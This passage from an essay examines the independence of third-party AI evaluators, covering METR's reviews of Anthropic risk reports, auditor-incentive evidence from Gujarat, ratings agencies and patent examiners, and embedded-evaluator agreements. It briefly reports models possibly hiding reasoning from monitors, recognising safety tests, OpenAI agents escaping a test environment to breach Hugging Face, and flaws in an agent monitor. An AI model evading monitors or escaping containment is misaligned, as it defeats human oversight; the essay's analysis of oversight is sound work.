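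PwC's clearance of Facebook looks mistaken, though much of the data harvesting took place before the two years it covered. The FTC's 2019 order required future assessors to gather and test evidence themselves rather than rely primarily on management's assertions, which suggests the FTC thought earlier assessments had relied too heavily on them. An assessor that mostly checks whether a company follows its own description of its controls can miss a risk that the description leaves out, even if it completes every step.

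### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR also starts from the company's own account, but it publishes its disagreements one by one. In its risk reports, Anthropic argues for a particular estimate of how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe. It has given METR some nonpublic material. For the main claims in a report, METR gives separate verdicts on whether Anthropic presents the evidence adequately, whether the reasoning holds, and whether METR agrees. METR rates an issue as critical if it is likely to affect the report's key conclusion, significant if it raises real doubt about a claim without threatening that conclusion, and minor if it matters less than that.

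Anthropic argued in a pilot report that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning actions the models might take on their own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR spent about two months reviewing it. An earlier draft of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues with the report. The final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant issues, after Anthropic had dealt with many of METR's points. The totals understate how much changed, since some of the final 12 issues were new and Anthropic had settled other points in conversation.

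One of these corrections concerned a fact about how Anthropic had trained Opus 4. The model can write out its reasoning before it answers, and monitors check that text for signs of bad intent. If training penalises suspicious-looking reasoning, a model may learn to hide it. METR therefore asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions about the training. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

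That is among the clearest public cases of corrective feedback, because an outsider's question exposed a doubtful belief inside the company and the company changed its claim. It also depended on Anthropic's candour. METR tried to check the company's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but by the time it published, it had interviewed only one, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's. METR also had no direct way to verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into each new model.

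Other objections survived the revisions. METR thought Anthropic was too confident that Opus 4 had not recognised its safety tests as tests. If the model had, its good behaviour in them would prove little. In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on a later model, Opus 4.6, and the same worry was part of its main disagreement. METR also knew of some mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. Anthropic revised this report too, so METR reviewed both the version of 11 February and a new one of 3 March. A company can quickly reword an overconfident claim, but finding out how a model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test takes new research.

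### Agreeing with a conclusion while rejecting the argument

METR was more critical in May 2026. Anthropic's February report had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 45%. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that such answers could not establish that the risk was very low.

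Five of the 16 employees had at first chosen a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of another threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR objected that contacting only the people with worrying answers could bias the result, although it saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. Anthropic's report then stated: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." METR learned from correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR's original review treated this as a significant issue because Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one.

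METR published an updated review alongside the original. The update left out the miscounted answer and a smaller complaint, that the report had dropped the word "modest" when describing the software improvements. METR expected Anthropic to correct both, so it was giving credit for edits that Anthropic had not yet published. Readers can at least compare the two versions to see which corrections METR expected.

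The larger faults remained in both versions. Anthropic could fix a miscount by changing a sentence, but these faults called for a new survey and a better argument. The survey was small, and its title and wording might have led staff to give reassuring answers. METR's earlier experiments on programmers had also made it doubt that people can judge how much AI affects their own work. Anthropic's argument addressed whether AI could automate research completely, but left out the possibility that AI could speed up research dramatically while people still chose its direction. For future surveys, METR recommended more participants, neutral wording and an option for chances below 1%.

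METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of the model and months of public use without credible reports that Opus 4.6 was automating any dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had the report's evidence.

A pass/fail system cannot record this kind of result. Someone who only wants to know whether Opus 4.6 is dangerous needs only METR's agreement. But a developer may use the same method on its next model, which could be more capable, and a survey that can't be used to distinguish a 1% chance from a 45% chance may then produce the same reassuring result. Checking later whether the conclusion was true wouldn't expose the problem, because it probably was true. The summary "METR agrees that the risk is very low" is accurate but omits the finding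 that Anthropic most needed to act on.

The timing of the reviews also affected their verdicts. In March METR said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already spent weeks in public use without a major incident. That evidence existed only because Anthropic had released the model before METR finished its review. In May METR wrote that without outside evidence it would have asked for much more information, and would have called some issues critical if the answers did not satisfy it. An evaluator working before launch would have had little such evidence and might have failed the same report. Because these reviews came after release, they could not delay it, and they do not show whether Anthropic would hold back a model on METR's advice.

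### The dispute over the early-warning threshold

By August 2026, the question had shifted from whether AI could replace researchers to how much it was speeding them up. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for that month included an updated threshold for the automation of AI research and changes to how the company reviews such reports. One way to cross the threshold is if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would have before. For this to count, it must also be plausible that AI's contribution to research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and that the trend will continue to accelerate.

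METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's Risk Report. The October review, of the section on misalignment, was light and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic's feedback led to minor changes in the review's text but not in its conclusions. Such disclosures make it easier for readers to judge whether a company's feedback helped the reviewer or put pressure on it.

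METR had far more access for the November review, which dealt with the pace of research. In its public report, Anthropic said research had accelerated by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

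The public statement was true but could easily mislead readers, who could not tell from it whether the figure was 1.97 or 1.2. A reviewer who checked only whether each sentence was accurate would have passed it. METR could see the problem because it had read the private version, but outsiders had no way to notice it.

Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR thought it plausible the threshold had been crossed by 15 July, but that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards the view that it had not. By November, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the threshold looked already crossed, after reading her colleagues' wider assessment of research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and calls the result unsurprising.

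On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its stock-market flotation that it had met the threshold. It said it based this judgment on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. The day before, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements can both be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

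Anthropic's claim had therefore changed a great deal since August, but its conduct had not visibly changed. The company's policy for this situation includes plans to record critical development work and use AI to look for security threats and worrying behavior by people or AI systems. But Zinner found that Anthropic described itself in the filing as still "evaluating the implications", and did not specify which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected from them.

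### Whether the reviewers caused the changes

The dates leave it uncertain whether METR's review led to Anthropic's reversal. METR examined the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. On 26 October Anthropic's first filing warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November the company added that this had already occurred, and warned that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. Anthropic had therefore begun to change its account before METR published its verdict, but after METR had spent 11 weeks asking about the same subject. A company that is about to sell shares also has legal reasons to disclose risks, and the reason Anthropic gave for its reversal concerned future models, whereas METR's finding concerned July.

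The earlier corrections are easier to attribute, because METR documented its question, Anthropic's first answer and the revision that followed. But nobody knows what would have happened without METR. Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing team wrote its own review of the pilot report, and it might have found the same errors given more time. There is also no comparison group of similar reports without outside review. Companies that invite reviewers may be more careful or more confident of a good result than those that don't, so comparing the two would be misleading.

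A developer could produce better evidence of a reviewer's effect with little extra work. Before sending out a risk report, it could randomly choose which sections an outsider will review and keep dated drafts of every section. If the reviewed sections changed much more than the others, the reviewer would be responsible for most of those changes. This comparison would still miss fixes the developer made beforehand because it knew any section might be chosen.

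The cases also provide little evidence about what happens when a reviewer and a company seriously disagree. METR endorsed Anthropic's conclusion about the level of risk in October 2025 and again in March, May and November 2026. A company can correct an argument much more easily when the reviewer already accepts its conclusion. If METR had found the risk high, Anthropic would have had to choose between defending its estimate and restricting a model it was already selling.

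The public record probably omits both successes and failures. A fault that Anthropic's staff fix after a message in the Slack channel they share with METR may never appear in a published count of issues. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of METR's May and October 2026 reviews, and a harsh review that a company suppresses never enters the public record. For the May review, Anthropic reduced this risk by letting METR say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if it was never published.

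## Who chooses, pays and later hires the auditor

METR reviewed Anthropic's reports at Anthropic's invitation, and most other overseers of AI also depend on being chosen. A company that chooses its own auditor can end up with a lenient one without asking for leniency or even wanting it.

When companies choose their own auditors, lenient auditors can gain clients even if every auditor is honest. Suppose half of the auditors fail 40% of the systems they review, the other half fail 10%, and each half starts with 50 clients. A company keeps its auditor until it fails a review, then picks another at random. In the long run the lenient auditors will have 80 of the 100 clients, and the share of systems that fail will have dropped from 25% to 16%, without any auditor changing its standards. If companies ask around before choosing, the shift toward lenient auditors is stronger, and strict auditors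 who keep losing clients have a reason to relax their standards. Companies can also shop for a low price, which favours auditors who skip expensive tests.

### The pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on these pressures, and on how to relieve them, comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor every year. The auditor measures pollutants on three visits and sends the results to the plant and the state regulator. Auditors needed technical qualifications, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify anyone who filed false reports. But plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

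*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the regulator. They randomly placed about half of 473 plants under new rules and left the rest to choose and pay their own auditors as before. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the tests and a small profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay did not change.

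Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some of the plants under the old rules, whose auditors weren't expecting it. For airborne particles, these auditors had reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, but the back-checks found 59% above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit. Only 19% of the back-checks fell in that range, whereas many more would have if plants had been cleaning up just enough to comply. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

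The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly one reading in twenty. Even audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come just from attracting more honest firms. Some false reporting continued. Under the new rules, 39% of auditors' particle readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

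Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the clear improvement was in water pollution, and the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator, which saved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The average also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and capping the most extreme readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Still, better audits led to changes at the plants, which is more than the public record shows for most reviews of AI. The regulator's powers probably mattered a great deal, because it had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten in the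 year before the experiment, so managers had reason to fear an accurate report.

### Why the package cannot be taken apart

Every plant under the new rules got all the changes at once, so the experiment cannot show which of them produced the results. The sample was too small to test each change separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubted that some would work alone. If a central pool paid the auditors but plants still chose them, plants could still pick lenient ones. With back-checks alone, a reputation for leniency would still help auditors get work. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of the tests.

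Auditors under the new rules were already reporting more pollution in the first year, before their pay depended on accuracy. When accuracy pay began, the pollution they reported jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, interrupting a steady decline. Accuracy pay probably made them more honest, but its start date was not randomised, so anything else that changed for those plants at the start of the second year could have caused the jump. Tentative evidence suggests that back-checks also had a separate effect, since auditors who had recently been back-checked at a plant under the old rules reported more accurately at other plants under those rules.

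The Gujarat experiment therefore did not test what would happen if a government copied only the central pool. Strict penalties had existed in Gujarat all along, but auditors had little reason to fear them while nobody re-measured their readings. This fits the decision model, in which a penalty deters little if the chance of exposure is tiny.

### Ratings agencies and garages

Finance offers a more direct test of the effect of payment, because one ratings agency changed who paid it. Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, while Standard & Poor's went on charging investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's while investors paid it, and the gap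 disappeared after it switched to charging issuers.

That alone doesn't show that the new ratings were worse, since the old ones could have been too harsh. But Standard & Poor's raised its ratings only where the conflict of interest was greater, on bonds that promised higher fees or had lower credit quality. A general correction for harshness would not obviously follow that pattern. Two other studies that Duflo and colleagues cite also suggest that conflicts of interest affect ratings. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that within a single agency, the team monitoring existing ratings of complex debt was more accurate than the more commercially minded team that issued them.

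Competition among reviewers does not necessarily make reviews more reliable when the reviewed company chooses its reviewer. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) studied the growth of a third agency, Fitch, in a market that Moody's and Standard & Poor's had dominated. As Fitch gained market share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings predicted default less accurately. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett and colleagues, 2013) found a similar pattern in 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 American garages. Garages with more local competitors passed more vehicles, and were more likely to lose the customers whose vehicles they failed. Drivers wanted their vehicles to pass, and most of the harm from a false pass fell on other people, through air pollution.

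Neither study randomised competition, and Fitch's growth coincided with other changes in the bond market. But both results are what one would expect if customers leave strict inspectors. The same could happen in AI, where lawmakers hope that demand for audits will attract more auditors. More auditors would ease the shortage of specialists, but would also make it easier for a developer to replace one that objects. If several evaluators review the same system, however, the developer can't escape a bad report by choosing someone else. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum (2026), a network of evaluation organisations, calls for developers to adopt this arrangement and for evaluators to be free to explain where they disagree.

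### The prospect of a job

An auditor who expects no further fees from a company may still hope to work there. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) studies this incentive among US patent examiners, the government employees who decide whether an invention deserves a patent. It reports that examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. They were also lenient towards other firms that might have hired them, especially in years when firms were recruiting, which is hard to explain if examiners simply joined firms whose work they already admired. The patents they granted seem to have been weaker, judging by how often later patents cited them.

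The patent evidence suggests that the hope of a job makes reviewers more lenient, at least where a favourable decision is worth money to the employer. It could in principle make them stricter if employers are looking for rigour. The employer does not need to make an offer or drop a hint, because the examiner only has to know who is hiring. A penalty on the patent office would not affect an examiner who has already left.

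Organisations that evaluate AI and companies that develop it recruit from the same small pool of specialists. When METR assessed the pace of research at Anthropic in 2026, one of its evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, according to *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), which cites METR's disclosures. People also move in the other direction. Evaluators who used to work for AI companies may still own shares in them, because employees usually have to wait before they can sell their equity, so a favourable report could make its author richer even if nobody paid for it (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*).

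### Money and friendships around AI evaluators

METR has removed the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing cash from the companies it evaluates. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for the 2026 assessment but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. Gyges objects that tokens are the main product AI companies sell, so a gift of tokens worth millions of dollars is still financial support. Tokens are less tempting than cash because METR can't pay its staff with them. But a research programme that relies on free tokens would have to shrink or find new funding if the gift stopped.

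The links through donors are less direct and harder to judge. Coefficient Giving, a major funder of nonprofit work on AI, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving also funded the organisation from which METR split off. Gyges, who sets out these links, accepts that METR has mostly cut the tie, but notes that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had financed at RAND, a research organisation. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but admits to having no proof. METR has about $71 million in recent commitments, so it could probably survive losing one $10 million grant.

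Transluce, another nonprofit evaluator, received 32% of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. All of this money came as unrestricted donations, none of it from the companies themselves, and Transluce says it has done no paid evaluations. Still, more than a third of its income came from people whose wealth may depend on the success of companies it might criticise.

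Such donors could push an evaluator either way. A donor with shares in Anthropic gains from a reassuring report, but many people who fund this work do so because they fear an AI catastrophe, and they might welcome an alarming one. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Many of its members regard AI as a grave danger, so those ties could bias an evaluator towards false alarms, while the ties to AI companies could bias it towards false clearances. The two biases might partly cancel out, but nobody has measured either.

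Friendships are harder to regulate than funding. METR works from a research centre that also hosts some staff of AI companies. Gyges argues that under the independence rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the client would normally have a conflict, and similar ties between the two firms' managers would matter too. Gyges is arguing about the standard METR should meet, and does not identify any METR finding that was distorted by friendship.

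### What AEF-1 requires

Evaluators have written their own standard, AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), which the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, and METR and RAND were also founding members. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that the European AI Office endorsed the standard's key provisions. Under AEF-1, an evaluator should have enough access to the model, computing power and time to do the work properly. It should at least be able to put open-ended queries to the model, and it should control its methods and how it presents the results. The clauses on conflicts of interest have attracted the most criticism.

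Clause 2.2 of AEF-1 bars the company under review from having organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Bak-Coleman points out that it doesn't bar a competitor from having such control. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, in April 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. If Anthropic still holds its stake, another part of AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. Unlike the company under review, a competitor with influence over the evaluator would gain from a false alarm.

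Clause 2.3 requires an evaluator to publish and follow a policy on conflicts of interest, but leaves much to the evaluator's judgement. METR's policy tells staff to write down every potential conflict in full, then ask whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would trust the assessment materially less after reading what they wrote. This is a demanding test, but staff have to imagine the outsider's answer. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman 2026) argues, from an outsider's position, that trust should fall. The essay traces how the same wealthy investors fund AI companies and charities, how those charities fund evaluators, and how staff move among all three. It asks readers how they would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" paid for the inspectors.

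Clause 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose conflicts relevant to a particular evaluation, and comes with a checklist. One item covers shares, including those held by a spouse or dependant, but Bak-Coleman notes that no item covers a sibling's shares. Another item is whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or its direct competitors, so METR could correctly answer "No" for its evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic. This item also doesn't cover people who have just left a developer. One contributor to METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, had recently left OpenAI, and the report's checklist did not show this.

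Other fields closed these gaps long ago. The journal *PNAS* asks about competing interests from the previous 48 months. American heart specialists treat a tie to a competing manufacturer as relevant, and someone with such a tie may discuss a treatment guideline but not vote on the recommendations that the tie affects. Both rules could be added to AEF-1 in a few sentences. Two other problems that Bak-Coleman raises would be much harder to fix: the donors' own stakes in AI companies and the pressure to protect future access.

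### How evaluators can answer

Evaluators have been unusually open about their conflicts. Much of the case against METR and Transluce comes from their own disclosures, which suggests they aren't trying to hide their ties. But disclosure only helps readers decide how far to trust a report, and they can't calculate how much to discount it. Disclosure also doesn't remove the incentive, because an evaluator who wants a job at Anthropic still wants it just as much after telling the public.

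Another defence is that few people have the necessary skills, and AI companies trained many of them. Anthropic lists expertise first among the things evaluators need. A rule that excluded everyone with a past employer, friend or donor in the industry might leave reviews to people who would miss the faults, and under DeAngelo's definition of audit quality, being unbiased doesn't make up for missing a fault. However, scarcity is a better argument for letting people with conflicts contribute than for letting them decide. Under the heart specialists' rule, people with conflicts can share what they know but can't vote.

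The Forum's open letter asks embedded evaluators to refuse any reward that depends on what they find, to have no other significant business with the developer, and to stay outside its ownership and governance. Anthropic also wants evaluators that do not depend on it financially or operationally. These rules would stop a developer from paying for a particular finding. But in the examples of the ratings agencies, garages and patent examiners, the pressure came from business or jobs that might follow, and no contract had to mention a finding. The rules should also allow accuracy pay like Gujarat's, which depended on whether a back-check agreed with the auditor, not on whether the plant was clean or dirty.

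Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that donors have moved their shares into charities and that former employees have sold theirs. Those facts would weaken the case against particular people, but they would do less to answer the complaint that the public has no reason to trust a system in which the industry's investors and former staff supply both the money and the reviewers. Reviews can still be accurate when the public has little reason to trust them. METR's reviews found real errors in Anthropic's reports despite these ties, and a fully independent panel could miss such errors.

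### Pooling the money

Koivula and Tlaie propose taking the choice of assessor away from the developer. Leading AI companies would pay into a common fund, perhaps 0.05% of what they invest in general-purpose AI, and the fund would choose and pay the assessors. At 2025 levels of investment, each of the largest companies would pay about $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors would rotate between companies after a set period and have a protected way to report interference.

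With a pooled fund, an assessor would not lose a client for writing an unfavorable report, but somebody would still have to allocate the money. The plan suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, bring the founding members together and provide the first money. It would also give industry a say in who qualifies as an assessor and which methods they may use. If contributions are voluntary, the fund's managers must keep the contributors happy, and an assessor that offends all of them could struggle to get work. Gujarat's experiment avoided this problem because the researchers raised the pool's money themselves and assigned auditors at random. A compulsory levy run by a public body would come closer to that design, as would choosing assessors at random from a qualified list. But Gujarat had dozens of audit firms to choose from, and there may be only a handful of qualified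 assessors for some AI risks.

Even slight dependence on a developer can affect an auditor's decisions. In the earlier example, an audit firm with a 40% chance of losing a $5 million client if it reported a fault never reported one. Suppose a pooled fund cuts that chance to 4%. Some risk might remain because the fund's managers sometimes avoid an assessor that a developer has complained about. The expected loss from reporting falls from $2 million to $200,000, and the probability of an unsafe system at which the firm would report falls from an unreachable 500% to 50%. This is a large improvement, but the firm would still clear a system that it thought was 40% likely to be unsafe.

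A fund would also have to compete with money that developers spend directly. Anthropic and Accenture have each announced investments that average at least $200 million a year, several times the largest contribution in Koivula and Tlaie's plan. If most well-paid evaluation work still comes from developers, an assessor on a pooled contract has reason to stay on good terms with them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single body that would both accredit and fund evaluators. This would make evaluators less dependent on developers but more dependent on the clearinghouse, which could end an evaluator's career by withdrawing its approval.

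*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines 12 African evaluation projects. It found that projects which designed their own tests but did not control the money, computing power and model access they needed were at most partly independent. It counts a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control while the grant lasts, but free credits from a provider as only partly under its control, because the provider can withdraw them. A fund could buy credits to replace the free ones, but the developer would still decide who gets access to an unreleased model unless the law gave evaluators a right to it.

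Pooling also doesn't remove the temptation for reviewers to please a developer that might later hire them. A long ban on working for a company after reviewing it would, but it might also lead specialists to turn down nonprofit salaries and join developers instead. A milder rule would require anyone discussing a job with a developer to stop reviewing it until the talks end. Even this could hurt a small evaluator. METR's team for the 2026 assessment of Anthropic was the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, so losing one of them could have cut its capacity by more than a third.

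## Evaluators inside AI companies: access and the right to publish

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer can still lose its access to the developer's models, records and staff. For a nonprofit, V in the decision model is mostly the chance to examine the developer's next model. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators see much more than before. This should help evaluators find faults, but it also gives them more access to lose if they report what they find.

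### Why tests of a finished model were too narrow

Until recently, outsiders usually tested a model's final checkpoint, the saved version that the developer was about to release. These evaluations could involve very little new testing. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 for its evaluation. It ran a few tests but relied mainly on its earlier research and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text, which appeared in Anthropic's report on the model.

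AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped a testing environment and breached Hugging Face's systems. Apollo Research is an organisation that studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

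Apollo's argument goes beyond this incident. Some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. For example, a model with bad aims might try to corrupt the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures around a model, including whether its monitors cover everything the model does. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than usual.

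METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI systems, spent three weeks examining the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found vulnerabilities in it, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected live systems, though METR has not verified this. A test of a finished model would have missed them because they were in the monitoring system.

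Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it made this argument, so it had something to gain. Its point about timing is still right, since a test at the end of development can't prevent an accident that happens earlier. But an embedded evaluator might not have prevented the break-in, because a handful of people can watch only a fraction of a large company's experiments.

OpenAI also controlled what outsiders could learn afterwards. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only external investigation, in which three researchers worked in OpenAI's offices for six days. They had seven questions, agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. California's law on frontier AI did not require OpenAI to report the incident, because the law covers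 only a narrow class of accidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk.

Deep access is more useful for some questions than for others. Goyal and colleagues simulated three kinds of audit with small neural networks as the auditors, varying each auditor's size, the number of queries it could make and how much of a model's inner workings it could access. Extra queries and a larger auditor helped more than internal access in estimating how differently a model treated two groups of people. But internal access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had passed off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another. In a test of whether large language models were lying, most of the benefit of internal access came from the first internal layer available to the auditor.

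Most of the audited models were tiny, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over to frontier systems. The simulations also left out documents, logs and interviews, which METR has relied on heavily in its work inside Anthropic. Still, the results suggest that inside access matters most when an evaluator's evidence might be false.

### What the companies promised and what they agreed

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow the pace of development, with embedded evaluators as a first step. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that OpenAI would also embed evaluators with employee-level access. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, published on 18 September, links to statements supporting embedding by Amodei, Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

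Companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which, according to Anthropic, they pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that pledge without giving anyone employee-level access.

Anthropic's terms for METR come close to the stronger promise. Six METR staff have company equipment, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic also works with the evaluators Accenture and SecureBio.

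OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), offers them "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and thinks the agreements plausibly satisfy the White House accord, which OpenAI cites. But he argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge, which the announcement does not mention. The difference matters when an evaluator finds something unexpected, because someone with an employee's access can investigate a system that nobody thought to list, while an assessor with a fixed scope has to ask permission.

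| Evaluator and host | Scope and length | Redaction and delay | Conversations with staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people assess risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic has no veto, but can require redactions in predefined categories | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people spend four months on four claims about whether models subvert control | OpenAI can redact confidential information, though not just because a finding is unfavourable, and can request a delay | Apollo can publish what it learns from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
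| METR at OpenAI | The first phase covers one large training run; a second assessment, of monitoring, has only preliminary agreement | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay | Discussions with the responsible staff, as the assessment requires |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Alignment and safeguards, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay | Discussions with the responsible staff, as the assessment requires |
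| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' inner workings, mainly to monitor and debug training | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay | Discussions with the responsible staff, as the assessment requires |

Apollo's agreement is the most specific about what Apollo will assess. It lists four claims: training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, strong tests do not provoke such behaviour, models have not attempted it during internal use, and monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. A single recorded attempt would refute the third claim, so the agreement partly answers Cotra's complaint that AI companies rarely say anything about risk that outsiders could falsify. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends organising all embedded evaluations around such claims, but warns that the evaluations may achieve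 little if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

Goodfire is closer to a contractor. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to make their models safer, although it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may well improve OpenAI's models, but it gives the public less assurance than an assessment written for outsiders would.

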